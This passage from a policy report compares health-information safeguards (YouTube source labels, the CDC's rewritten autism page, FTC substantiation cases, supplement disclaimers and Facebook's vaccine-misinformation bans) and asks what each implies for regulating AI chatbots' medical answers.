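Several experts criticised the scheme when it began. Joan Donovan, then at Harvard, told Scientific American that many people reach misinformation on YouTube through links on Facebook and Twitter, which the scheme did nothing about. The shelf also left YouTube's ranking algorithm unchanged, so misleading videos could still appear in the ordinary results below it. Corey Basch, a public health researcher, doubted that people went to YouTube to watch official bodies' videos, which usually draw far fewer views than those of popular creators. Letting individual clinicians apply partly answers her objection. The philosopher Sven Bernecker argued that the criteria favour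 established institutions and hide real disagreement among experts. Wen-Ying Sylvia Chou, a co-author of the paper, said that the group had "struggled" with the idea of consensus because powerful institutions had historically excluded some people and ideas.

It is unclear how much the panels help viewers. According to the National Academy of Medicine's 2021 paper, no public data showed which labelling strategies worked. YouTube's help pages explain in detail who qualifies, but give no figures on how many viewers notice the panels or are better informed by them.

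### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

HON's reviewers and YouTube both assumed that institutions with proper procedures would publish sound information. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it failed on 19 November 2025, when the CDC rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism.

The CDC had stated on the page that vaccines do not cause autism. In the new text, it called that statement "not an evidence-based claim", saying studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and a note attributing this to an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. Kennedy, the health secretary, said he had ordered the change himself.

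Large studies have repeatedly found no link, including one with more than 650,000 Danish children. No study can rule out every possible effect, so the CDC's new standard would disqualify almost any statement that a medicine is safe.

The label "From a US government health agency" would have been accurate both before and after the change, although the page's message had more or less reversed. The new text fails the first principle, as defined in the National Academy of Medicine's paper, because it does not fit the best available evidence. But the CDC still qualified under YouTube's published criteria, which admit government bodies as a category because of "government accountability rules".

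The paper anticipated part of this. It noted that the CDC had already removed scientific guidance after allegations of political pressure, and that a government's transparency depends on "the leaders currently in office". It still concluded that platforms could generally treat government bodies as credible, partly because Congress oversees them. In 2025, congressional oversight preserved only the heading.

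HON's audit would hardly have done better, because both versions of the page had a named publisher, a date and references. A reviewer could have objected only under the principle about backing up claims, and HON's own experts agreed less on that principle than on any other.

A platform in this position lends authority to a misleading page if it leaves the label on. If it removes the label, it has to judge the content, which source labels were supposed to make unnecessary, and an American company would have to judge against its own government. The best approach is probably to compare several bodies that do not answer to the same government, such as WHO, the NHS and medical societies, and to tell readers when they disagree. Independent bodies can still be wrong together, as WHO and the CDC were at first about how COVID-19 spread.

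### What a source label could mean on an AI answer

A YouTube video comes from a channel with an owner, but an AI answer may draw on many publishers. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism, and the chatbot retrieves the CDC's page, an NHS page and a blog. It could attach an accurate source label to each link, but the parent would still be reading a sentence that none of the three publishers wrote, and the labels would not show how the model combined the sources. Two official labels might even hide the fact that the two official sources disagree. If the model answers from its training alone, there is no identifiable publisher to label.

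One alternative is to certify the chatbot itself, as HON certified websites. A developer could easily meet five of HON's eight principles by publishing a privacy policy, contact details, its sources of funding, its advertising rules and a reminder to see a doctor. The other three, on authors' qualifications, references and support for claims, would be harder to meet because a chatbot has no qualified author, and its references and support can change from one answer to the next. HON's reviewers could approve a website in 80 minutes because its text didn't change during the review. An auditor of a chatbot would need to test a large sample of answers and repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model.

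Auditing a developer's process could still be worthwhile. An audit modelled on the PIF TICK could check which medical sources the developer uses, how quickly it replaces outdated guidance, and whether clinicians review the results. But users might take the seal as a promise that the answer they are reading is right, as Burkell's students probably would have.

A more precise option is to link each sentence to the passage that supports it. Someone who reads "two tablets every four hours" could then open the NHS page and find the daily limit. Few would do so, judging by the people Eysenbach and Köhler observed, and chatbot users have less reason to look because they already have an answer. Testers or software could compare sentences with their sources for the user. That would catch many invented or distorted claims, but it would only show that the answer matched its source, so an answer that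 accurately repeated the CDC's new text on autism would pass.

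## Evidence rules for health advertising in the United States

In the United States, a company must have evidence for a health benefit before advertising it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces this duty, which lawyers call substantiation. Unlike a voluntary quality seal, which mostly covers the publisher's procedures, substantiation is mandatory and applies to the claim itself. Hundreds of companies withdrew claims about COVID-19 after the FTC wrote to them. But the rule covers only marketing, so it doesn't apply to most of what chatbots tell users about health.

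### What an ad claims and what supports it

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", including false advertising. *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, written by FTC staff and published in December 2022, explains that an ad is deceptive if it contains a significant misrepresentation or omission likely to mislead people acting reasonably. Advertising covers almost anything a seller does to promote a product, including packaging, press interviews and paying influencers.

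FTC staff first identify what the ad claims. Express claims are stated outright, while implied claims are anything else a reasonable reader would take from the ad as a whole. In one hypothetical example from the guidance, an ad for a supplement called "Cold Away" says only that the product boosts the immune system and helps maintain a healthy nose and throat in winter, but pictures beside the text show people sneezing. Readers would probably conclude that the product prevents colds, so the seller needs evidence that it does. The seller's intent is irrelevant, so the FTC does not have to prove it.

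An ad can also deceive by leaving something out. For example, if a herbal sleep aid is safe by itself but interferes with common drugs for anxiety and depression, the seller should disclose that. By the same principle, an ad for paracetamol would probably be deceptive if it gave the dose and the four-hour gap between doses but left out the daily limit.

A disclaimer often doesn't stop an ad from being misleading. The FTC considers a disclosure insufficient if a significant minority of consumers still come away with the false claim, and a disclaimer cannot simply contradict the ad. FTC guidance gives the example of an app that promises to treat acne with flashing lights, then adds in equally large type that it is "for entertainment purposes only". Neither that disclaimer nor the one federal law requires on supplement labels is enough to correct a misleading claim. A chatbot that recommends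 a specific dose and then says it cannot give medical advice has much the same problem.

After identifying what an ad claims, staff examine the support for it. A health claim needs "competent and reliable scientific evidence", meaning research that qualified experts have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The seller must consider all the relevant research, including unfavourable studies. Testimonials are never enough. Advice from a health authority isn't enough on its own either. An authority may recommend something on the best available evidence before anyone has shown that it works, so the seller must examine the underlying studies.

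The FTC only has to prove that a supplement seller lacked adequate evidence when it ran an ad, not that the supplement is useless. A similar rule for AI would require developers to show how they tested their systems' medical answers, instead of leaving regulators to find the wrong ones.

### How many trials does a health claim need?

The 2022 guidance is strictest about randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets a product and who gets a placebo or other comparison. "As a general matter", FTC staff wrote, sellers will need such trials in humans to support a claimed health benefit. Staff allow an exception where a trial isn't feasible and experts accept high-quality observational studies instead. For example, a trial of whether a supplement protects eyesight in old age might take ten years. In its previous guide, from 1998, the FTC also called trials the most reliable evidence,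 but it set no fixed formula and considered every type of study.

Industry lawyers objected that the FTC staff guidance overstated the law. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* (2022), a law firm's commentary, argues that the FTC was trying to raise the standard even though courts had rejected earlier attempts. It cites a case in which a court accepted Bayer's review of existing clinical studies as support for digestive health claims about its probiotics. A second legal commentary, on JD Supra, also found that the guidance did not match binding law. Kelley Drye was hardly neutral, since it was defending Quincy Bioscience against a legal challenge over the same standard. Its claim that trials had become "the only form of evidence that will suffice" was also exaggerated, because the guidance makes exceptions.

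The leading court decision, which concerned the pomegranate juice seller POM Wonderful, gives some support to each side. POM had spent more than $35 million on medical research by 2010. In one small study, a measure of plaque fell by up to 30% in ten patients with narrowed neck arteries who drank the juice for a year, and rose by 9% in nine patients who drank none. Two larger randomised trials, with 73 and 289 participants, then found no significant difference on that measure between juice and a placebo. Both trials were complete by 2006, but in 2008 and 2009 POM ran a $1 million campaign that featured the 30% figure and left them out.

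The FTC ordered POM to stop making misleading claims. It also barred the company from claiming that any product treats or prevents a disease unless at least two randomised trials supported the claim. A federal appeals court upheld most of this order. In *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, Judge Srinivasan (2015) wrote that the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements, and that the FTC could require one trial before POM made a disease claim but had not justified requiring two for every such claim. The order would have kept consumers from learning that a supplement prevented a disease even if a single large trial had convinced every expert. Srinivasan added that a seller with weaker evidence could make a claim if it effectively disclosed the limits of the research.

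The order against POM required trials for claims about diseases but not for more general health claims. The 2022 guidance applies its expectation of trials to "health-related benefits" of any sort, so the critics' concern about its scope is reasonable. The guidance states that it does not have the force of law.

Under Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chair in 2025, the agency has returned to a looser standard in at least one case. NextMed sold memberships for access to clinicians who could prescribe weight-loss drugs such as Wegovy. It advertised that users lost an average of 53 pounds, or 23% of their body weight, but according to the FTC it did not know their starting weights or which drugs they took. Kelley Drye's *The FTC Takes a ShOt at Telehealth Program for Allegedly Deceptive Pricing* reports that the company and its principals agreed to pay $150,000 over this and other alleged deceptions.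 The proposed 2025 order lets them support future claims with "tests, analyses, research, studies, or other evidence" that qualified people have evaluated objectively, without requiring a particular kind of test.

The amount of evidence the FTC expects therefore depends partly on who runs the agency. The looser wording might suit chatbots well, because the obvious way to support a claim about a chatbot's accuracy is to test a large sample of its answers. But the natural way to support a claim that the chatbot makes its users healthier would be a randomised trial.

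### Quickwork, from warning letter to penalty

In May 2020 the FTC wrote to Eric Nepute, a chiropractor in St Louis, about unsupported COVID-19 claims for some of his products, and advised him to check his other claims. According to the FTC, he continued to market vitamin D and zinc under the name "Wellness Warrior". The agency alleged that he and his company, Quickwork, had claimed that the supplements worked at least as well as vaccines and that COVID-19 patients who got enough vitamin D were "52% less likely to die".

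The Justice Department sued on the FTC's behalf in April 2021, alleging that the defendants had no competent evidence for their claims and had misrepresented some of the studies they relied on.

In November 2022 Quickwork agreed to an injunction and a $1 million penalty, part of which the court suspended because the company could not pay. Nepute kept fighting the case, and on 19 July 2023 the court ruled against him on several claims. It found no reasonable basis for saying that zinc treats or prevents COVID-19, or that either supplement matches the vaccines. Two weeks later he agreed to an injunction and an $80,000 penalty. The Justice Department's *Permanent Injunctions and Judgment of Over $1 Million in Civil Penalties Entered* combines both penalties in its title, including the suspended amount, so the defendants owed less in practice. The injunctions bar them from advertising supplements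 as COVID-19 treatments without competent and reliable evidence.

The government won more than three years after the warning letter, and by then most Americans had long since decided whether to get vaccinated. Limiting Nepute's future advertising did not help anyone who had already skipped a vaccine because of his ads.

### Why penalties and refunds are hard to get

The FTC normally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive ad. It can order the company to stop and seek penalties if the company breaks the order. It can also send a company formal notice that the FTC has already found a certain practice unlawful, and the company then risks penalties if it continues that practice.

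Congress made an exception in December 2020 with the COVID-19 Consumer Protection Act, which allowed penalties for a first violation if the deception concerned the treatment, prevention or diagnosis of COVID-19. The maximum was $46,517 per violation by early 2022. The law applied only during the federal public health emergency, which ended on 11 May 2023. If somebody made Nepute's claims about flu today, the FTC could not seek a penalty on the same basis. Congress would have to pass a new law to create a similar exception for AI medical advice.

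Refunds also became harder to obtain. For years the FTC had used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to ask federal courts to return money to deceived customers. A week after the Quickwork complaint, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) does not allow this. The FTC called refunds a "fundamental part" of its work and asked for the power back in *Stopping COVID-19 Fraud and Price Gouging* (2022), its testimony to a Senate subcommittee. It can still seek refunds in slower or narrower ways, for example when a company breaks a specific FTC rule, and companies can agree to pay in a settlement.

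Refunds would be a poor remedy for bad chatbot advice. Someone who took a dangerous dose after following a free chatbot's advice paid nothing that could be refunded, and refunding a paying user's monthly subscription would not cover the cost of treating liver damage.

### Did the warning letters work?

The FTC dealt with most false COVID-19 advertising by letter. It told companies to stop making the claims and, as it announced in 2021, to report within 48 hours what they had done. Staff had contacted more than 350 companies by April 2021, according to the FTC's *Protecting Consumers During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), and more than 425 by the time the FTC (2022) testified to the Senate. Some letters seem to have been about earnings or financial relief, not health.

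The FTC does not seem to have published a compliance rate for all these letters. The best available figure is from FTC official Richard Cleland, who estimated compliance at over 95% in August 2020, when the agency had sent roughly 300 letters, according to the trade publication Natural Products Insider. The FTC's 2021 staff report says that the "vast majority" of recipients took corrective action. According to the agency, all 30 companies in one round of letters that year appeared to have removed their claims. The FTC had also sent copies of those letters to platforms such as Facebook and YouTube.

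These are the FTC's assessments of its own work, and they measure whether companies removed the wording. By Cleland's account, most companies deleted their references to COVID-19 and only a few stopped selling the product. A customer who had already read the ad might never have learned that anything was wrong with it. The FTC sometimes requires more than deletion. It ordered the seller of Whole Leaf Organics supplements to notify customers and retailers that his product would not treat or prevent COVID-19. A similar order could be useful for chatbots, because the developer often knows which accounts received a faulty answer.

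Several senators thought that the FTC was being too gentle. At a February 2022 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Stopping COVID-19 Fraud and Price Gouging* (2024), Richard Blumenthal complained that the letters were "not even a slap on the wrist" and that the agency had brought only three cases under the new law in more than a year. Samuel Levine, the FTC's head of consumer protection, defended the letters as a way to get claims taken down quickly, according to LexBlog. He was clearly right about speed, given how long the Quickwork case took. But letters probably work because recipients fear a lawsuit, and they may lose their effect if lawsuits are rare.

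Formal cases have been rare. The FTC settled or won rulings in more than 200 cases about health products between 1998 and 2022, eight or nine a year. By comparison, a popular chatbot probably answers 200 health questions in less than a minute.

The task is less hopeless than that comparison suggests, because an order against a major AI developer could change the answers that millions of people get, while an order against a supplement seller changes only that seller's ads. A handful of companies supply the most popular chatbots, so eight or nine cases a year might be enough. The letters would be harder to adapt. The FTC attributed much of their success to the fear of federal litigation among small "fly-by-night outfits", and a large AI company can afford to spend years in court. The company would also have no fixed wording to delete within 48 hours.

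### What the FTC has done about AI

The FTC has focused mostly on what companies say about their AI tools and much less on what the tools generate, apart from a policy on AI accuracy that it proposed in 2026.

The clearest medical example is HeHealth, whose app Calmara used AI to look for sexually transmitted infections in users' photos. HeHealth advertised an accuracy of more than 94% for over ten infections. In June 2024 FTC staff demanded its evidence. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, they found that HeHealth had trained and tested the model partly on images from people who had never taken a diagnostic test, so nobody knew whether those people were infected. They also found that HeHealth had assessed the model's performance on few images, and that the app could detect only visible signs such as lesions, which made it unreliable for people without symptoms. Four of the five authors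 on the company's study were its employees or paid consultants.

By mid-July HeHealth had agreed to withdraw the app, delete users' personal data and refund US customers whose purchases it had not fulfilled. The process took about a month and did not require a court. FTC staff had also sent HeHealth a formal notice about unsupported health claims, so the company could have faced penalties if it had continued.

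The FTC could do the same to a developer that advertised its chatbot as accurate as a doctor. But a developer that makes no medical promises for its general-purpose chatbot has nothing to substantiate, so the duty to substantiate claims would discourage such advertising without correcting the chatbot's answers.

Workado sold software that it said could detect AI-written text. An FTC order made final in August 2025 requires the company to have evidence for the accuracy it advertises, but does not require it to pay anything (Skadden, *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A company that sold an AI detector for labelling medical articles would need the same kind of evidence, because a detector that is often wrong would label human work as AI-generated and miss some AI-written text.

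The FTC came closest to policing AI output itself in its case against Rytr, a writing assistant that could generate customer reviews. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that Rytr's reviews contained specific details unrelated to the user's input, and that people could post them to deceive shoppers. Rytr settled that December and accepted a ban on offering any service that generates reviews.

On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, it was to review past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC concluded that its original complaint had not described a violation of the law. It quoted Ferguson's earlier dissent, in which he objected to banning a tool "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud". The law firm Skadden sees less enforcement over what AI products can do and continued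 enforcement over false claims about them.

The Rytr case is an imperfect guide to regulating chatbots' medical advice. Rytr's reviews could deceive shoppers only if a user chose to post them, whereas someone who follows a chatbot's wrong dose hasn't misused the tool. The reasoning about tools with both honest and dishonest uses suggests that the current FTC is unlikely to act on dangerous health answers, but it doesn't settle whether the FTC could.

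### When a chatbot's answer becomes an advertisement

Whether the FTC can regulate a health claim as advertising depends mainly on whether a seller created or used the material to promote its product. The FTC's guidance on books gives the example of "The Miracle Cancer Cure", a book about the powers of a herb, whose author doesn't sell the herb and has no connection to anyone who does. However wrong the book is, it is non-commercial speech and falls outside the FTC's power over advertising. If a herb seller quotes the book to promote its product, the quotation becomes advertising and the seller needs evidence for what it implies.

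An unpaid chatbot answer closely resembles that book. The answer that led to twelve paracetamol tablets a day named no brand, and the chatbot's developer would earn nothing from the tablets. The developer does sell subscriptions, however, so the answers are arguably its product. The FTC might then rely on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which is not confined to advertisements. That argument would be less familiar than a false advertising case, and the developer would probably raise the First Amendment, which gives false statements more protection outside advertising.

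A chatbot's product recommendation should count as advertising if a company paid for it. Under the FTC's guidance, a book that mentions a brand because the manufacturer paid for it counts as advertising, and readers must be told clearly about the payment. If a supplement company paid a developer to have its chatbot recommend one brand of magnesium to people who sleep badly, the company would need evidence that magnesium helps with sleep. The developer could also be liable, since the FTC can pursue anyone who takes part in deceptive marketing. The same should apply to a product link that earns the developer a commission.

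The rules are harder to apply when an ad appears next to a chatbot answer that no advertiser paid for. For example, the chatbot might say that magnesium cures insomnia, while an ad below gives only a brand name and a price. The ad makes no health claim, but a reader who sees both could easily conclude that this brand cures insomnia. The FTC holds sellers responsible for claims they imply by linking to someone else's material, even when the material is "two clicks" away, but in the FTC's example the seller chose the link. If software matched the ad to the answer, the seller may never have seen the chatbot's claim.

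The law is clearest when a seller runs its own chatbot. If an assistant on a pharmacy's website tells customers that a supplement will prevent colds, the pharmacy has made an advertising claim, whether a person or software wrote it. The pharmacy must have evidence for the claim before it appears, which is difficult when the assistant composes a new answer for each customer. A careful pharmacy would limit the assistant to claims that someone had already checked, but would lose much of the flexibility that made a chatbot attractive.

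## The compulsory disclaimer on dietary supplements

Most dietary supplements sold in the United States carry a notice that the government has not evaluated the claims on the label. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 (DSHEA) lets companies make many health claims without approval as long as they print this notice. The notice is the closest older parallel to a compulsory warning on AI health answers, because it appears on true and false claims alike. In most experiments, shoppers overlooked or discounted the notice, and some mildly worded statements that the evidence was weak made claims more convincing.

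### Freedom to make a claim in exchange for a notice

The 1994 law defines a supplement as a product, such as a vitamin, mineral or herb, that people swallow to add to their diet. Supplements can go on sale without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer must ensure that the product is safe and have evidence for its claims.

The rules for a supplement's label depend on the type of claim. A structure/function claim describes how an ingredient affects the normal working of the body, as in "calcium builds strong bones". Companies can make such claims without asking the FDA, which has no power to review them before sale, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Dietary Supplements* (2012). They cannot claim that a supplement treats a disease, such as by relieving arthritis pain, because that would make it a drug. Health claims, which link an ingredient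 to a lower risk of disease, need FDA review first.

To make structure/function claims, a supplement company must print this notice in bold type: "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration ..." FDA rules require the notice to be next to the claim or linked to it by a symbol such as an asterisk, and to appear on every panel of the label that has a claim.

The disclaimer's second sentence has many misreadings to correct, because readers don't distinguish between types of claim the way the law does. In *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025) surveyed 4,403 US adults, about half of whom saw one of several labels for a fictional supplement called "Viadin H". Around 40% of those whose label mentioned heart health or heart function thought the supplement would reduce the risk of a heart attack,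 compared with about 20% of those whose label mentioned the brain. Some of that 20% were probably answering at random, since nobody could have heard of Viadin H. The survey varied the claims but not the disclaimer, so it doesn't show whether the disclaimer would have helped.

### Pearson v. Shalala and the four levels of evidence

The FDA originally authorised a health claim only if qualified experts largely agreed that the evidence supported it, a standard called "significant scientific agreement". Harrison (2000), in *The Pearson Decision*, lists four claims that failed to meet it. Three linked a substance to a lower risk of disease: antioxidant vitamins for certain cancers, fibre for colorectal cancer, and omega-3 fatty acids for heart disease. The fourth was that supplements are a better source of folic acid than food.

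Durk Pearson, Sandy Shaw and two organisations sued Donna Shalala, then the health secretary, and won on appeal in the D.C. Circuit's *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999). The court held that the FDA had not justified the ban under the First Amendment, partly because the agency had not considered whether a disclaimer about the quality of the evidence would prevent the claims from misleading people. The court told the FDA to clarify its standard and consider disclaimers for all four claims, according to The Tan Sheet's *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999).

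After that ruling, the FDA had little ground for banning a weakly supported claim if a disclaimer could correct the impression it gave. The agency therefore needed evidence about how readers understood claims and disclaimers, as well as evidence about the nutrients themselves.

Progress was slow. Harrison complained 18 months later that no new claims had appeared, and in February 2001 a district court told the FDA to draft a "short, succinct, and accurate" disclaimer for one of the claims. In 2003 the agency introduced an interim system with four levels of evidence. Claims at the top level needed no qualification. Those at the three lower levels, often called B, C and D, are known as qualified health claims, and their required wording became less favourable as the evidence got weaker.

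### Do shoppers take in the notice?

In a 2015 Health Affairs paper, researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital reviewed 11 studies of the supplement notice. Consumers mostly overlooked it or said it did not change their view of the product, according to *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* in the Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter. Even after reading that the FDA had not evaluated the product, many still believed that it had. In the largest survey, of 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users wrongly thought that a government agency had to approve products such as herbal remedies as effective before sale. Many consumers dismissed the notice as "a mandatory statement of liability protection", according to the trade publication MM+M.

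*Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) summarises two experiments by Mason, Scammon and Fang that compared the notice with a specific warning. In the first, 78 supplement users assessed a fictitious energy product. A warning that taking too much could cause high blood pressure, a heart attack or a stroke made the product seem less safe, though also more effective. The standard notice made no difference. In the second, with 199 people and a diet supplement, again only the warning worked. People who already used supplements viewed the product more favourably after seeing the notice.

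Green and Armstrong go too far in drawing a much broader conclusion from 18 experiments, that they found no evidence compulsory disclaimers benefit consumers. They oppose such rules on principle and ran their own experiment for a court case against one. Some of the studies they rely on are tiny, including one that compared 15 men who saw a disclaimer about a herbal prostate remedy with nine who did not. They also report that compulsory messages consistently increased confusion, but one disclaimer they describe, stating that two drug companies were unconnected, cut wrong answers among 600 doctors and pharmacists from 58% to 46%.

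The evidence on the supplement notice itself is more consistent, and it suggests that a general notice does very little.

### When a qualified claim sounds stronger

Graded statements ought to do better, since they tell shoppers how strong the evidence is for a particular claim. In *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts*, Derby and Levy (2005) tested them on 1,920 shoppers in five American malls. Both worked at the FDA, although the paper gives only their own views. Each shopper looked at two food labels and rated how certain the science behind the claim was. Some labels described the evidence in words, such as "promising but not conclusive" for level B or "very limited and preliminary" for level D. Others gave it a letter grade, like a school report card.

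Shoppers did not rate the science as less certain when the wording described weaker evidence. They ranked the letter grades in the right order, but those who saw a B on tuna (omega-3 and heart disease) or a C on eggs (selenium and cancer) were more certain of the science than those who saw the same claim without a grade. Under the FDA's system, a claim without a qualification was supposed to have the best evidence, so both grades should have lowered shoppers' certainty. Only the D on spaghetti sauce (lycopene and cancer) made them less certain.

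Derby and Levy suggest that shoppers read the whole label as marketing, so a mild reservation makes the manufacturer look balanced and honest. This explanation fits the results, though the experiment did not test it directly.

*Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims* describes a larger online experiment that the FDA ran in 2007 with 7,440 adults. This one included supplements. Respondents rated the evidence from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong) and how likely the product was to reduce the risk of the disease. The table compares qualified and unqualified claims on supplements.

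| Claim and level of evidence | Words: rated evidence | Words: expected benefit | Letter grade: rated evidence | Letter grade: expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega-3 and heart disease (B) | +0.31 | −0.20 | +0.52* | +0.54* |
| Olive oil fats and heart disease (C) | −0.68 | −0.08 | −1.13* | +0.37 |
| Green tea and breast cancer (D) | −1.32* | −1.20* | −1.62* | +0.31 |
| Green tea and prostate cancer (D) | −0.69 | −1.17* | −1.02* | +0.05 |

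*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

The B grade again made the claim look better supported than no grade did. The D grades are more troubling, because people who saw them understood that the evidence for green tea was poor but expected as much benefit from it as people who saw no grade. On foods, a C grade lowered people's rating of the evidence by 1.22 points but raised the benefit they expected by 0.54.

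Worded disclaimers did better this time, at least for claims with the weakest evidence. The FDA's wording on green tea and breast cancer called a benefit "highly unlikely", and people who read the worded disclaimers on green tea expected less from it. *Health Claims Conveying Limits To Scientific Support Evaluated In FTC Study*, in The Tan Sheet, reports an FTC study which also found that strong disclaimers could significantly change how much proof people thought a claim had. The FDA reasonably concluded that none of the schemes it tested was "entirely effective", but blunt wording seems to work better than mild wording.

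Sellers have a reason to fight blunt disclaimers. Fleminger, a tea company, sued the FDA over the disclaimer for green tea. By 2011 the required text included "FDA does not agree that green tea may reduce that risk". In 2012 a federal court rejected that sentence because it negated the claim, but allowed a version in which the FDA has concluded that there is "very little scientific evidence" for the claim. The Pearson ruling encourages the FDA to allow a weak claim with a disclaimer, but the Fleminger ruling limits how plainly the disclaimer can contradict the claim.

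### The FDA may ease the rule on placement

On 11 December 2025 the FDA announced that it was considering requests to drop the rule that the disclaimer must appear on every label panel with a claim. Kyle Diamantas, who runs the agency's food programme, wrote in its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025) that the change would reduce clutter and costs. He acknowledged that the agency had "rarely, if ever, enforced this requirement". The FDA expected to propose a new rule unless it found significant problems, and it would not enforce the old one in the meantime. Companies must still print the disclaimer somewhere on the label and link every claim to it.

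Private lawyers had been more active than the FDA. In *CRN Applauds FDA Clarification on DSHEA Disclaimer After Years of Industry Advocacy* (2025), the Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade association for supplement makers, complained of a recent rise in class actions against companies that printed the notice on only one panel. It hoped that the FDA's letter would prevent such lawsuits. On 6 May 2026, the council petitioned the FDA for a rule confirming that one boxed notice is enough if symbols on the other panels point to it.

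Pieter Cohen, a doctor who studies supplements, objected that the change "undermines the ability of consumers to understand the true health effects", according to HealthDay's *FDA May Reduce How Often Supplement Warnings Appear on Labels*. The health department replied that the notice would be no harder to find. The notice achieves little even when it appears on every panel, so the change will probably not affect many purchases. But it would reduce the companies' obligations under the 1994 bargain while leaving them all the freedom they got in return.

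### From the supplement bottle to "AI can make mistakes"

A line such as "AI can make mistakes" appeals to developers for the same reasons that the notice appeals to supplement companies. It costs almost nothing to display, and after an injury the company can point out that it warned the user. But the line would appear under both the faulty paracetamol advice and the corrected version, so users could not tell from it which one is dangerous. Mason and colleagues' results suggest that a specific warning about the daily maximum would work better. However, the developer's system would have to detect the danger to add that warning, which is much harder than printing the same sentence everywhere.

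The best argument for a disclaimer is that it tells readers the regulator has not checked the claim. Shoppers cannot learn that by looking at a bottle, and nearly half of the adults in the 3,500-person survey had it wrong. In another experiment, participants who had a short lesson on the 1994 law rated supplements as less safe and less effective than a control group did. This suggests that the information is useful, and that the notice may fail because people don't take it in.

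"AI can make mistakes" doesn't indicate that an answer is unreviewed, since doctors make mistakes too. "No doctor has checked this answer" would be more useful. Users would probably stop noticing it if it appeared under every answer, as they have with the supplement notice, so it would work best on a service where clinicians had reviewed some answers and users could see which ones. Chatbots now attach warnings of any kind to far fewer health answers than they once did, so requiring this line would at least restore some disclosure.

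Grading the evidence in each answer is more ambitious, and it could backfire. A chatbot that calls the evidence for a supplement "promising but not conclusive" may seem careful and so be more persuasive, much as the B grade was. The 2007 experiment suggests that developers who grade answers could partly remedy this by also grading those with strong evidence, since people distinguished all four levels when the strongest supplement claims carried an A. Developers should also say plainly when a treatment probably won't work, because a low grade alone did not lower people's expectations. Shoppers' reactions to tuna labels are only a rough guide to how people read a chatbot's answers, so experiments on AI warnings deserve more weight.

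Legislators should be careful about what they give developers in exchange for a disclaimer. Supplement companies got only limited freedom in 1994. They still need evidence for their claims and cannot claim to treat a disease. A law that let chatbots answer any medical question with a warning below the answer would be far more generous, because users ask chatbots for diagnoses and treatments, which the supplement notice rules out.

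## Facebook's rules against COVID-19 vaccine misinformation

In December 2020, Facebook began deleting posts that made certain false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. It based its list of claims largely on advice from health authorities. Unlike the supplement notice, which appears on true and false claims alike, this policy required somebody to decide which claims were false. Facebook removed millions of posts, but the most detailed outside study found no clear fall in engagement with anti-vaccine content. A chatbot developer could enforce such a list more easily because its own system writes the answers, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the list worked.

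### What Facebook removed, demoted and labelled

Before the pandemic, Facebook had removed health misinformation on only two occasions, both local emergencies. One was a deadly measles outbreak in Samoa in 2019. Facebook's parent company, Meta, adopted a broader rule on 28 January 2020, according to its request for advice on the policy (Meta, 2022). Facebook would delete a claim worldwide if there was a public health emergency and health authorities said the claim was false and could directly contribute to imminent physical harm.

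On 3 December 2020 Facebook extended the bans to false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, such as that they contain microchips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook says it will remove COVID-19 vaccine misinformation* (2020). In February 2021 it added false claims about vaccines in general, including that they cause autism. By 2022 it banned 80 claims. Facebook also used three milder measures.

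| Measure | Which posts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Those making a claim on the list | Facebook deleted the post, and repeat offenders could lose their page or group |
| Fact-check label | Those that an outside fact-checker had rated | A warning screen covered posts rated "false" or "altered", while milder ratings added only a label |
| Reduced distribution | Those rated false, and some alarming vaccine posts that broke no rule | The post appeared lower in people's feeds |
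| Information panel | Any that software recognised as being about COVID-19, true or false | The post carried a link to official information |

The bans did not cover jokes, questions or personal stories. A user could ask "Do vaccines cause autism?" but not assert that they do. According to PolitiFact, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Congress in March 2021 that people often say unverifiable things that "speak to their lived experiences", and that Facebook should be careful about restricting such statements. Facebook also exempted politicians' posts from fact-checking, although some politicians were prominent sources of misinformation.

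### Who decided what was false

Facebook said that it left judgements about truth to WHO, the CDC and other health authorities, but it chose which claims to ask them about. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, examined some of this correspondence. Its *Policy advisory opinion 2022-01, Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023) describes how Meta asked one authority whether COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks. The authority replied that there was no evidence of this and that unfounded fear could lead people to refuse vaccination. It also noted reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination. A good answer to a worried patient would mention both the lack of evidence for heart attacks and the myocarditis cases, but a list of banned claims can reflect only the lack of evidence.

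The best-known mistake in Facebook's list of banned claims concerned the origin of the virus. On 8 February 2021, Facebook banned the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". It allowed the claim again on 26 May, citing "ongoing investigations", according to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a company post with later updates. Nobody had proved the claim in the meantime, but Facebook could no longer treat it as debunked.

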